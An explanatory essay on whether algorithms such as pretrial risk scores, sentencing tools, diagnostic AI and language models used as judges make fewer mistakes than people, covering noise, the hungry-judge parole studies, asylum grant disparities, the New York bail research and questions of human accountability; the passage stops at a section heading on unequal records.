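# Can algorithms reduce human error, and who is responsible when people and machines share a decision?

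## What is claimed when algorithms are offered as a cure for human error?

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computed rule, score or model output to make or influence a decision about a person. A court may consult a risk score before releasing an arrested person, a bank before lending, and a parole board before releasing a prisoner early. These algorithms are often simple. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts consult before trial, turns nine facts about a defendant into points. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools in criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find that most of those now in use rely on older statistical methods of this kind. Few use machine learning, in which a program tries many formulas on past cases and keeps the one that predicts best.

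The case for algorithms starts with the errors people make when they decide alone. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) argues that algorithms can counteract or even eliminate the cognitive biases psychologists have found in human reasoning, because they rely on statistical predictors rather than mental shortcuts. He adds that they can also perpetuate discrimination. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) says more bluntly that, compared with judges, an algorithm for bail (release before trial) is "less biased, and it is not at all noisy".

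Dinah PoKempner answered this case in *Can Algorithms Save Us from Human Error?* (2019), an essay in Human Rights Watch's annual World Report. The organisation had already published the text in December 2018, for the seventieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She concedes a good deal before she objects, and the steps of her argument need to be tested in different ways.

1. People judge badly. Emotion, prejudice or even low blood sugar can cloud a decision, with dire results for human rights. The law has long made room for this, through standards such as the "reasonable" man or woman and allowances for diminished capacity. Studies of real judges and officials can show how large the problem is.
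2. Machines may predict better, since they can find patterns in masses of data that no human mind could process. To test this, researchers must ask whether algorithms make fewer mistakes than people on the same cases.
3. Data carry the world's prejudice, poverty and unfairness into the output. PoKempner points to tools that predict crime, reoffending and creditworthiness. Audits might correct some of the damage, though companies are loath to expose their trade secrets. Here the test is whether algorithms remove prejudice or repeat it.
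4. Rights need somebody to hold accountable, and without such a person "it is nearly impossible to vindicate human rights". That raises a question for philosophers, whether responsibility can really disappear when people and machines decide together, and one for lawyers, whom the law holds answerable.
5. A judge should not give responsibility away, even to a better predictor. PoKempner allows that a well-trained algorithm may sentence more rationally than a "hungry, angry, or prejudiced judge". She still thinks it an offence to human dignity to absolve the judge. No error rate can settle that; it depends on whether there is something wrong in being judged by a machine, even an accurate one.

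She concludes that people should keep these tools under human control and use them only where they strengthen rights, remedies and responsibility, but she offers no evidence on whether human control improves the decisions.

Her objection about responsibility does not depend on machines being inaccurate, so proof that an algorithm errs half as often as a judge would answer only part of the essay. But proving that nobody is responsible for the algorithm's mistakes would not show that the judge makes fewer.

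### Predictions, decisions and who answers for them

A prediction is an estimate of something unknown, such as the chance that a prisoner will commit another crime. A decision is the action someone then takes, such as granting or refusing parole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a simple notation to keep the two apart. They write an algorithm's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is unrecorded information, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is irrelevant factors, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner. The judge may therefore know more than the algorithm, but also has more distractions. Much of the dispute about accuracy is over whether the extra information helps judges more than the distractions hurt them.

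In criminal courts, algorithms are usually used for decision support, which means the algorithm gives advice and a person formally decides. In making that decision, a judge may have aims unrelated to prediction, such as retribution or deterring others. A tool can therefore predict well and still change nothing if judges ignore it.

Predictions about people can produce false positives, in which a person is wrongly flagged, for example as dangerous or fraudulent, and false negatives, in which a person is wrongly cleared. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. If 50 of 1,000 arrested people will reoffend, a useless rule that clears everybody is still 95 per cent accurate, with no false positives and 50 false negatives.

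Most tools produce a probability, and somebody has to choose the point at which it counts as "high risk". A court that sets the threshold at 20 per cent will hold more people who would have done no harm than one that sets it at 60, but it will release fewer who go on to offend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call this choice normative rather than empirical. It fixes how many harmless people a society will lock up to prevent one crime, and no amount of data can settle what that number should be. A parole board that adopts a vendor's threshold also accepts the vendor's judgement on that question, whether or not anybody on the board notices.

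In the dispute about responsibility, accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, while liability is a legal duty to compensate, or to bear a penalty, for harm. One often exists without the other. A company can pay damages without explaining what its software did, and a minister can face hard questions in parliament about a scheme for which no court will award damages. PoKempner's complaint is mainly about accountability, so compensation alone would not resolve it.

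### Systematic error and noise

Human error can be systematic, leaning in one direction on average, or it can be noise, which is unwanted scatter. Algorithms have a much stronger claim to cure noise than systematic error. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) give the examples of two doctors in one city who reach different diagnoses for identical patients, and an official who decides differently in the morning and in the afternoon.

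Suppose three judges give the same offender sentences of three, five and ten years, when the right sentence is five years. Their errors are −2, 0 and +5. Squaring the errors keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling when they are averaged. The average of the squares, called the mean squared error, is (4 + 0 + 25) / 3 = 9.67.

Now look at the judges as a group. Their average sentence is six years, so they lean towards severity by one year: that is the systematic error. Their sentences also scatter around their own average, by −3, −1 and +4 years. The average of those squares is (9 + 1 + 16) / 3 = 8.67, which is the noise squared; the noise itself is about 2.9 years. The two parts add up exactly:

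mean squared error = (systematic error)² + noise²

9.67 = 1 + 8.67

The equation holds for any set of judgements because deviations from an average always sum to zero, which eliminates the term linking the two parts. In this example, nine-tenths of the error is noise. A three-year sentence from one judge does not correct the ten-year sentence another judge gives to a different man.

If a fixed rule replaces the three judges and gives everyone six years, the noise vanishes and the mean squared error falls from 9.67 to 1. A rule that gives everyone nine years also removes the noise, but the error rises to 16. The rule breaks even when its sentence is off by a little over three years. A consistent rule that is further off does more harm, on this measure, than the scatter it replaced, and it does so to everyone.

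This is why the advocates' promise of "no noise" is easier to defend than their promise of less bias. A fixed formula returns the same score for the same recorded facts. A language model that draws its words partly at random may not, and two clerks can record the same facts differently. But nothing comparable guarantees that a formula's systematic error will be small. The subtitle of Sunstein's article, "No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias", rightly qualifies only the claim about bias. Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, but in ordinary speech it means prejudice, and one can occur without the other. The three judges lean towards severity without treating any group worse than another, so discrimination, the unfair treatment of groups, needs separate evidence.

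The formula treats a sentence two years too long as equally bad as one two years too short, which anyone who thinks wrongful imprisonment is the greater evil will reject. It also requires knowing the correct sentence. Researchers can measure noise without knowing it, since they need only the sentences and their average. To measure systematic error, they need the correct sentence, which is five years in the example but which nobody can look up in a real courtroom. Most of the good evidence about human error is therefore evidence of inconsistency.

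### The hungry judge

PoKempner's remarks about low blood sugar and hungry judges recall *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. The judges averaged more than 22 years of experience and sat on two parole boards that handled about 40 per cent of the country's parole requests. They took between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions.

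At the start of a session, prisoners got a favourable ruling about 65 per cent of the time. The share then fell case by case to nearly zero, and returned to about 65 per cent after the break. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for the gravity of the crime, the time served, earlier imprisonments and whether a rehabilitation programme awaited the prisoner. They suggested, cautiously, that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easy answer of leaving the prisoner where he is. In support, they noted that favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and needed more writing (90 words against 47). They also found no significant effect of a prisoner's ethnicity, a result that gets less attention.

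The story soon entered the debate about artificial intelligence in law. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) traces it through scholarship, policy papers and opinion pieces. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for instance, answered worries about biased algorithms by saying that judges' rulings depend on whether they are hungry and whether the local football team won, a comparison that makes almost any software look good.

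The finding depends on the assumption that the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged this within months, after interviewing people who worked with the boards. They reported that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Within a session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and such prisoners win parole less often anyway. Lawyers with several clients could also choose the order of their cases and might present the strongest first. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. Chatziathanasiou points out that they did not say whether it had shrunk. They could also check the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days.

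Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires or errs. The judge heard 10,000 cases in random order, 36 per cent of which deserved a favourable ruling, in sessions of up to an hour. Favourable cases took longer, as they had in Israel, and the judge took a break early if the next case looked likely to overrun. This habit produces a steep decline in favourable rulings during a session, even though hunger plays no part in the simulation. With five minutes left, only 12 per cent of the favourable cases would still fit, against 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones, so the longer cases move to the next session and the last rulings before the break are nearly all refusals.

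The original researchers had also left out the last five per cent of cases in each session, which made the decline steeper because those cases were disproportionately favourable. Glöckner also thought the reported effect was too big for its supposed cause. A replication of the mental-fatigue experiments across 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, had found almost no effect. The psychologist Daniel Lakens made the same point, joking that if hunger affected people this strongly, society would descend into "minor chaos every day at 11:45".

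But Glöckner acknowledges that the simulation does not refute the finding. It assumes that judges could guess how long the next case would take, whereas Danziger and colleagues maintained that the judges knew nothing about it. Without that foresight, the artefact shrinks to a drop of about 15 percentage points. Even with it, the simulated judge starts each session with about 45 per cent favourable rulings, not the observed 65 per cent, and the high rate at the beginning of the day remains hard to explain.

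Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, ran another test in the same setting with 804 further rulings from 82 days, this time without cutting off the ends of sessions. The chance of parole fell from about 60 per cent to about 30. They compared prisoners with and without lawyers separately, tested several of Glöckner's predictions, and concluded that neither explanation accounts for the main pattern. Officials said the Israel Prison Service set the order of cases at random, which differs somewhat from the 2011 paper's account that the order depended mostly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived.

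A case's place in the queue now seems likely to have some effect, about half the size first reported. The cause is still unknown, though tiredness, hunger and mood would all fit. Two of the four researchers behind the new paper also wrote the original, and their agreement with the courts forbids them to share the data, so an independent team would have to start from the case files. A drop of 30 points still matters a great deal to a prisoner who happened to be ninth in line. Meier and colleagues also found that prisoners released early because of a favourable place in the queue went back to prison less often, which makes it hard to defend the refusals late in the queue as useful caution.

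The pattern also matters for accountability. When Danziger and colleagues surveyed judges, criminologists, social workers and lawyers, none of the groups knew of it, so nobody had been answering for it, whatever its cause. An advocate of algorithms can fairly reply to PoKempner that having a named human decision-maker makes accountability possible but does not guarantee that anyone will ask that person to explain their decisions.

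### The same case before another judge

Stronger evidence of human inconsistency comes from American asylum cases, in which immigration judges decide whether people who fear persecution at home may stay. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed some 140,000 decisions made by 225 of these judges over four and a half years, along with other records. Clerks assign nearly all the cases within a court at random, so over many cases each judge should see much the same mixture of good and bad claims. For a closer comparison, the study looked at one nationality at a time.

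| Court and applicants | Lowest judge's grant rate | Highest judge's grant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% |

The two Los Angeles judges had heard 117 and 118 Chinese cases, too many for chance to explain such a gap. The two New York judges worked in the same suite of offices. Large differences were also common in Miami, where half the judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50 per cent above or below their court's average of 30 per cent. A judge's gender and earlier career partly predicted the outcome.

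These figures measure only noise. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues say that an outlying judge is not necessarily wrong, since a judge with a very high grant rate may be deciding fairly among colleagues who are too harsh. In that case, moving every judge toward the average would make the court more consistent but make that judge's decisions less fair.

The gaps between judges have persisted. In 2007, individual New York judges refused between 9.5 and 91.6 per cent of asylum claims, according to TRAC, a research project that publishes American immigration records. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that, over six years, individual San Francisco judges granted asylum in between 4.8 and 97.1 per cent of cases. These newer ranges are weaker evidence than the 2007 comparisons because they pool all nationalities and because judges' caseloads differ in other ways,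 including how many applicants are in detention.

Events since then show how little agreement among judges proves. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), 279 immigration judges left or lost their posts during the fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and by June 2026 the courts were refusing 94 per cent of claims. Of 130 judges who had served throughout since 2021, three-quarters had become harsher. When nearly everyone loses, judges have little room to differ, so the measured noise must shrink. Anyone who looked only at the noise term of the formula would see this as progress. The denial rates do not show whether the courts are now nearer to the right answers or much further away.

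Court records always leave some doubt about whether two judges faced the same case. A noise audit removes that doubt by having several of an organisation's professionals judge identical files independently, then comparing the results. Two of the three people who wrote *Noise* ran one at an insurance company. Kahneman explained the measure in an interview that appears in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). It is the difference between the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of the two premiums. If one underwriter sets a premium of 8,000 dollars and the other 14,000, the difference is 6,000 and the average is 11,000, so the result is about 55 per cent.

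That was the median for the underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?*, though Kahneman gave a round figure of 50 in the interview. For claims adjusters, who decide what to pay out, the median was 43 per cent. In the book's survey of 828 senior executives from various industries, the median expected difference was 10 per cent. An investment firm that tried the same exercise found its analysts 44 per cent apart on average, Kahneman and Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly. Insurers and investment firms have strong financial reasons to get such numbers right, so indifference is unlikely to explain the size of the gap.

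An audit of this kind still cannot show what the correct premium is or what to do about the scatter. A formula is one remedy among several. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend more thorough training and more independent review on appeal, and Meier and colleagues mention compulsory breaks for judges. PoKempner also thinks that the answer to human error is sometimes to improve human judgement. Coglianese and Lai (2022) are friendlier to automation. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, they ask officials to proceed case by case and check whether a digital tool would demonstrably improve on the status quo. They think the choice should depend on which will work better, "human algorithms or digital ones", rather than on whether the machine is perfect.

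## Do algorithms make fewer mistakes than people?

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas for the same outcomes, such as who would succeed at college or break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the expert. Many of these formulas just added up a few recorded facts and could be worked out by hand.

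*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine that compared experts' predictions with those made by formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, they clearly beat the experts in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, while the experts clearly beat them in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formulas kept their advantage even over experienced experts. The experts did relatively worse when their information included an interview with the person, which casts doubt on the idea that a parole board learns most from meeting the prisoner.

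The algorithms' 10 per cent advantage is modest, and many of these studies had little to do with courts. But the result has held up across very different tasks, and an algorithm that only matches people can still be worth using because it costs almost nothing to run.

### Why a simple formula can beat an expert

Formulas owe much of their edge to consistency. An expert's noise lowers accuracy even when the expert's general idea is right. Suppose a parole officer believes, correctly, that young men with long records are the likeliest to reoffend. If the officer applied this idea in the same way to every file, the ratings would have a correlation of 0.5 with what the prisoners later did. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) In practice the ratings wander with the officer's mood and with whatever stands out in the file, so they have a correlation of only 0.7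 with the officer's own rule. If the wandering is pure noise, the accuracy of the actual ratings is the product of the two:

0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

A clerk who had the officer's rule written on a card would predict better than the officer, while knowing less.

The card can be short, because people often use less information than they think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Dhami and Ayton's experiment on bail decisions, in which a two-factor rule best described how three-quarters of the participants decided. Judges usually say they weigh many more factors.

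Experts have one real advantage over a formula, which is that they can notice unusual facts it leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore the formula. However, people make such exceptions too often, because each one feels justified by something special about the case. The studies that Grove and colleagues pooled suggest that experts' exceptions seldom make their predictions more accurate overall.

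### The New York bail study

Most of the early studies asked experts for predictions, which are easy to score. Judges' decisions are much harder to compare with a formula. In the best-known attempt, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) later used the same records in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. They counted about 1.46 million arrests, of which 758,027 required a judge to decide whether to release the defendant before trial.

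Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning program on data about defendants whom judges had released. The program builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, to estimate the chance that a defendant will misbehave if released, which mostly means failing to turn up in court. The researchers call this "crime", so their headline figures can mislead a reader who doesn't know the definition.

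Counting the crimes committed by everyone a program would release is impossible, because a judge jailed some of those people and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The judge's decision determines which outcomes enter the data. An invented example shows how serious this problem can be. Two hundred defendants have the same age, charge and record. Half of them seem agitated in court, which no database records but which, in this example, does signal a higher risk.

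| How the defendant seems | Released | Released, missed court | Jailed | Jailed, would have missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agitated | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
| Calm | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 28 | 100 | 52 |

A researcher has only the bottom row, without its last figure. Of the 100 people released, 28 missed court. Since everyone's record is the same, the researcher would naturally guess that 28 of the 100 jailed would have missed court too, but the true number is 52. A simulated algorithm that released all 200 would therefore appear to cause 56 missed court dates instead of 80. Assuming that jailed people would behave like released people with the same record makes the algorithm look better than it is whenever judges know something useful that the data leave out. Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption when they simulated a sentencing tool in Virginia and found shorter sentences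 and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that these results are therefore tentative.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Within a given courtroom and shift, New York's cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge with the same mix of cases releases 80, and 14 of them miss court. The strict judge has jailed ten more people and prevented four missed court dates.

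The algorithm can start with the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and jail the ten with the highest predicted risk. Because the judge released all ten, the researcher can look up what they did. If seven of them missed court, the algorithm would have prevented seven missed dates with the same ten extra jailings. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done, but it can't test an algorithm that releases defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. For those defendants, the team had to run simulations under several assumptions about how dangerous they might be.

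A second difficulty, the omitted payoff problem, is that the judge may care about something the algorithm does not predict. For example, a judge may expect a man accused of beating his wife to come to court, but jail him to protect her. That decision looks like a mistake if it is scored only on court appearances. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law gives judges a narrower aim there than in sentencing. They also checked other outcomes that judges might care about. In the simulation, all categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time. The gains remained when they allowed for judges' reluctance to jail people with a job or a spouse.

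In the simulation, the algorithm would have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. A city could not have achieved both reductions in full. The program did not decide any real cases, and a court using it would also have had to deal with lawyers, appeals and changes in how people behave.

The study also shows how judges go wrong. Their release rate fell as predicted risk rose, but then flattened out, so they treated the most dangerous defendants much like moderately risky ones. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from across the range of risk instead of working down from the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and hold low-risk people accused of something serious. When the team trained a program to copy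 the judges' decisions, without reference to crime, the copy did better than the judges in a data set of hundreds of thousands of cases.

### Which judges make mistakes?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat New York's judges as one group in their comparison. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that this requires strong assumptions: that all the judges have the same aims, that these aims do not vary with the kind of defendant, and that every judge learns the same amount in the courtroom. If any of these is false, a difference between judge and algorithm may reflect a difference in values or knowledge rather than an error.

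Rambachan assumes as little as possible and looks for decisions that nothing could justify. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age group, one judge releases many from the riskiest tenth while jailing many from the safest tenth. The behaviour of the released defendants is on record. For the jailed ones, the outcomes of similar defendants before more lenient judges set an upper limit on how badly they could have behaved. If the released group did worse than that limit, the judge has ranked people wrongly. Severity cannot explain the error, because a severe judge would have jailed the riskier group first, and neither can private information, because the limit already allows for the worst it could have revealed.

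Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. Between 48 and 56 per cent failed, depending on what the researchers allowed the judges to care about. Some judges will fail by chance when so many are tested, and correcting for this lowered the range to 20 to 32 per cent. The often-quoted finding that "at least 20%" of New York City judges make systematic mistakes is therefore a cautious lower limit, and it refers to five of these 25 judges. If misconduct includes rearrest as well as missed court dates, at least 64 per cent of the 25 fail.

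All the largest errors concerned defendants in the riskiest fifth or the safest fifth. The test found no mistakes by any judge among defendants in the middle. The judges who failed the test saw too little difference between defendants who were very likely to come to court and those who were very unlikely to. This matches what Kleinberg and colleagues found, though the method here assumes much more in the judges' favor.

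In Rambachan's estimates, replacing the erring judges with an algorithm only in cases at the two extremes never made things worse, and it improved the worst-case result by up to 20 per cent. Replacing them in every case could help or hurt, and under some ways of weighing a needless detention against a missed court date, it made the worst-case result up to 25 per cent worse. These estimates suggest that algorithms should take over only some decisions.

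Researchers using the test must still assume, without being able to check, that only the recorded facts they list can affect what a judge wants, as opposed to what the judge predicts. Suppose that married defendants were more likely to miss court, and judges also thought it worse to jail them. The data don't record marriage, so a judge who deliberately released married defendants would seem to have misjudged their risk. The cases also predate 2019, when New York changed its rules on when judges may set bail.

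### A score that courts really use

The researchers in these New York studies built their own algorithms. Courts use simpler products, and one of them, the Public Safety Assessment, did worse than the judge it was meant to help. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from a randomised trial of the assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 first arrests. The judge could release people on a signature or demand cash bail, and saw the assessment's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The other half allow a comparison between the assessment and an unaided judge.

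In those 943 cases the judge demanded cash bail 25 per cent of the time, and the score would have recommended it 36 per cent of the time. The two differed in 284 cases. In 195 of these the judge released someone without cash bail against the score's recommendation, and the researchers could see what happened next. In the other 89 the judge demanded cash bail when the score would not have recommended it, so the researchers could not see what would have happened without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the score could have had. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the score made significantly more mistakes than the judge, and most of the extra mistakes were false positives.

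This result contradicts the New York simulation less than it seems to. The Dane County score adds up nine facts, whereas the New York program looked for complicated patterns in a huge local data set. More importantly, the Dane County recommendation combines a prediction with a threshold. A separate formula turns the three risk scores into advice, based partly on how much misbehaviour the local authorities will tolerate. Only about 5 per cent of the people in the trial were linked to a new violent crime, so a rule that requires bail from more than a third of them will produce many false positives on that measure, however well it ranks them. Whoever set the threshold may therefore be responsible for some of the harshness seen in the trial.

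Whether the score or the judge makes "fewer mistakes" also depends on how one counts. Ben-Michael and colleagues add up the errors like this, where *w* is the weight of a false positive compared with a false negative:

total loss = false negatives + *w* × false positives

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge makes 12 false negatives (wrong releases) and 18 false positives (needless bail) in every 100 cases, and a harsher score makes 9 and 28. If both errors count equally, the judge does better, with a total of 30 against 37. If a county thinks needless bail is only a fifth as bad as a wrong release, the score does better, with a weighted total of 14.6 against 15.6. The two are tied when *w*, the weight of needless bail relative to a wrong release, is 0.3. The simple error rate sets *w* at 1, which few people would choose if asked.

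### How accurate are risk scores?

Because thresholds cause so much trouble, researchers usually measure a tool's accuracy without one, most often with the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Suppose two reoffenders score 7 and 4, and three people who did not reoffend score 6, 3 and 2. The tool ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, failing only on the pair of 4 and 6, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

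A review of six American pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found values from 0.64 to 0.73, meaning that the tools put between 27 and 36 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order. The larger studies of nine sentencing tools gave values from 0.57 to 0.75. An older analysis of 68 studies found that tools predicted violent offending (0.72) and sexual offending (0.74) somewhat better than crime in general (0.66). These scores are informative, but much less so than the word "algorithm" leads people to expect.

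Even these figures are weak evidence of accuracy. Most studies count a person as a reoffender after a new arrest or conviction, which depends on where the police look as well as on what the person does. AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool could rank everyone correctly by risk and still assign a 60 per cent risk to people who reoffend 20 per cent of the time. Few studies check whether the percentages are right, although a judge who reads "60 per cent" will naturally take it literally.

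The most famous of these tools is COMPAS, a commercial score for which its owner, Equivant, has published little documentation. It became notorious in a dispute over its treatment of black defendants. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared its predictions with those of ordinary people recruited over the internet, who read short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would be arrested again within two years. By majority vote, these people were right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well.

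The participants had help that judges don't get, so their results don't show that people in general are as good as the algorithm. They learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could work out how common reoffending was and adjust. A judge rarely hears what became of a defendant, and never finds out what a jailed one would have done if released. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) compared people with algorithms both with and without this feedback, and people did considerably worse without it. The vignettes also helped the participants by listing only relevant facts in a tidy, identical form, whereas a judge in a real case also has police reports, a victim's statement and the defendant's face to consider.

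The two-fact formula is the more lasting result, because the feedback did not help it. If age and past convictions predict as well as a commercial product, the extra questions in that product add very little. In the simulations that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, machine learning only sometimes predicts crime better than the older formulas. They suggest this may be because a court knows perhaps a dozen relevant facts about a defendant, too few to contain many hidden patterns for a program to find.

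### How predictable are people?

Courts might predict better if they collected more facts. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested that idea on an unusual scale in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, better known as the Fragile Families Challenge. They used a study of American children, most of them born to unmarried parents, which had followed more than 4,000 families from the child's birth and recorded nearly 13,000 variables. They gave 160 teams of researchers the data up to age nine and withheld what had happened by age fifteen. The teams had to predict six outcomes, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job.

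The organisers scored each entry by how much it reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for everybody. A perfect forecast would score 1, and predicting the average would score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Despite using thousands more facts and the best methods of the day, they did only slightly better than the organisers' benchmark, a simple formula with four variables.

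There are several possible reasons. Surveys miss things that matter, such as a helpful neighbour. Four thousand families may be too few to learn rare patterns from, so a larger study might do better. But some of what happens to a fifteen-year-old depends on events that took place after the age of nine, which no amount of data collected before then can include. Similarly, data about a defendant's past can't show that a future bus strike will make them miss court.

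These findings don't favor human judgment, since nobody has shown that a social worker with the same files would have predicted better. People and formulas both face a limit on how accurately they can predict someone's future, and a formula cannot turn a weak forecast into a strong one. Within that limit, a formula can still beat a judge by being consistent, and the New York studies suggest that it often does, especially with extreme cases.

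### Medicine, where machines have pulled ahead

Diagnosis is a different sort of task because the patient already has the disease, and a test, an operation or an autopsy can often confirm what it is. Results in diagnosis have changed quickly. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) announced that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of a set of cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced doctors.

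That comparison was not fair. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the 21 doctors, who averaged 20 per cent on the 304 cases, had not been allowed to use textbooks and other ordinary resources. They argued that such artificial conditions leave out much of the complexity of real practice.

Medical journals pick cases because they are strange, and a doctor who suspected a rare disease in every patient would do a lot of harm. These cases also always end in a diagnosis, so they cannot show how a system handles a patient with nothing much wrong.

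A study published in Science in April 2026 came closer to everyday hospital work. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026), researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center found that an AI model out-diagnosed doctors. In one case, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs had improved and then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the drugs were failing. The model found a history of lupus in the records and correctly suggested that this might have inflamed the heart. It had picked up a fact the team overlooked, the kind of broken leg that people are supposed to be better at noticing.

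Language models can read the notes, letters and reports that earlier tools had to ignore, so it is no longer true everywhere that a formula uses nine facts while a person sees the whole case. This should also narrow the judge's advantage in information, though it will not make the future itself more predictable. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a large language model on the Dane County cases, and it classified defendants less accurately than the human judge. Their paper dates from 2024, and models have improved greatly since, so this result is poor evidence of what a current one could do.

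### Language models as judges

Much of a judge's work is applying law to facts rather than forecasting, and researchers have begun to test language models on that as well. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Different versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent favored him. Sympathy influenced the human judges and precedent hardly did, while the reverse was true of GPT-4o.

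Posner and Saran followed this with *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a car accident dispute that 61 federal judges had decided. The main question was which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Both models have since had stronger successors.

These lopsided results show that a machine can ignore a sympathetic defendant when told to apply a rule. But "correct" means something different here than it does in a hospital, because the researchers set the right answer from their reading of the law. By that standard, a judge who bends a rule to avoid a cruel result has made an error, though many lawyers would say that bending it was part of the job. The experiments provide no way to distinguish such a judge from one who misread the statute. If half of experienced federal judges get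 a question wrong, the explanation is probably partly carelessness and partly that the test measures something they do not regard as their task.

An accuracy figure means more in some fields than in others. Doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right. In bail cases, the outcome is known for defendants who were released but has to be estimated for the rest. A criminal sentence has no outcome to check, unless one decides that its only purpose is to prevent reoffending.

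Mistakes are even harder to measure in asylum cases, because nobody can observe what would have happened at home to the people who were allowed to stay, and hardly anyone keeps track of those who were sent back. An algorithm would therefore have to learn from past rulings. In Miami, where judges disagreed so widely about Colombians, it might settle near the court's average. It would then give every Colombian with the same recorded facts the same answer, but nobody could tell whether that answer was right.

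## Do algorithms remove prejudice or repeat it?

A consistent rule can still be unfair to a whole group. Most risk tools leave race out, but that protects people less than it seems to. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that facts such as age and postcode often correlate with race. Black defendants in American records tend to be younger than white ones, so a formula that adds points for youth will, on average, give black defendants more points. Leaving out a sensitive fact such as sex can also do harm, because a tool that treats women like men with the same record may overstate the women's risk of reoffending.

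Algorithms produce discriminatory results mainly when they rely on records that reflect unequal policing, predict a poor substitute for the outcome that matters, or work less well for some groups than for others.

### Unequal records and the wrong target

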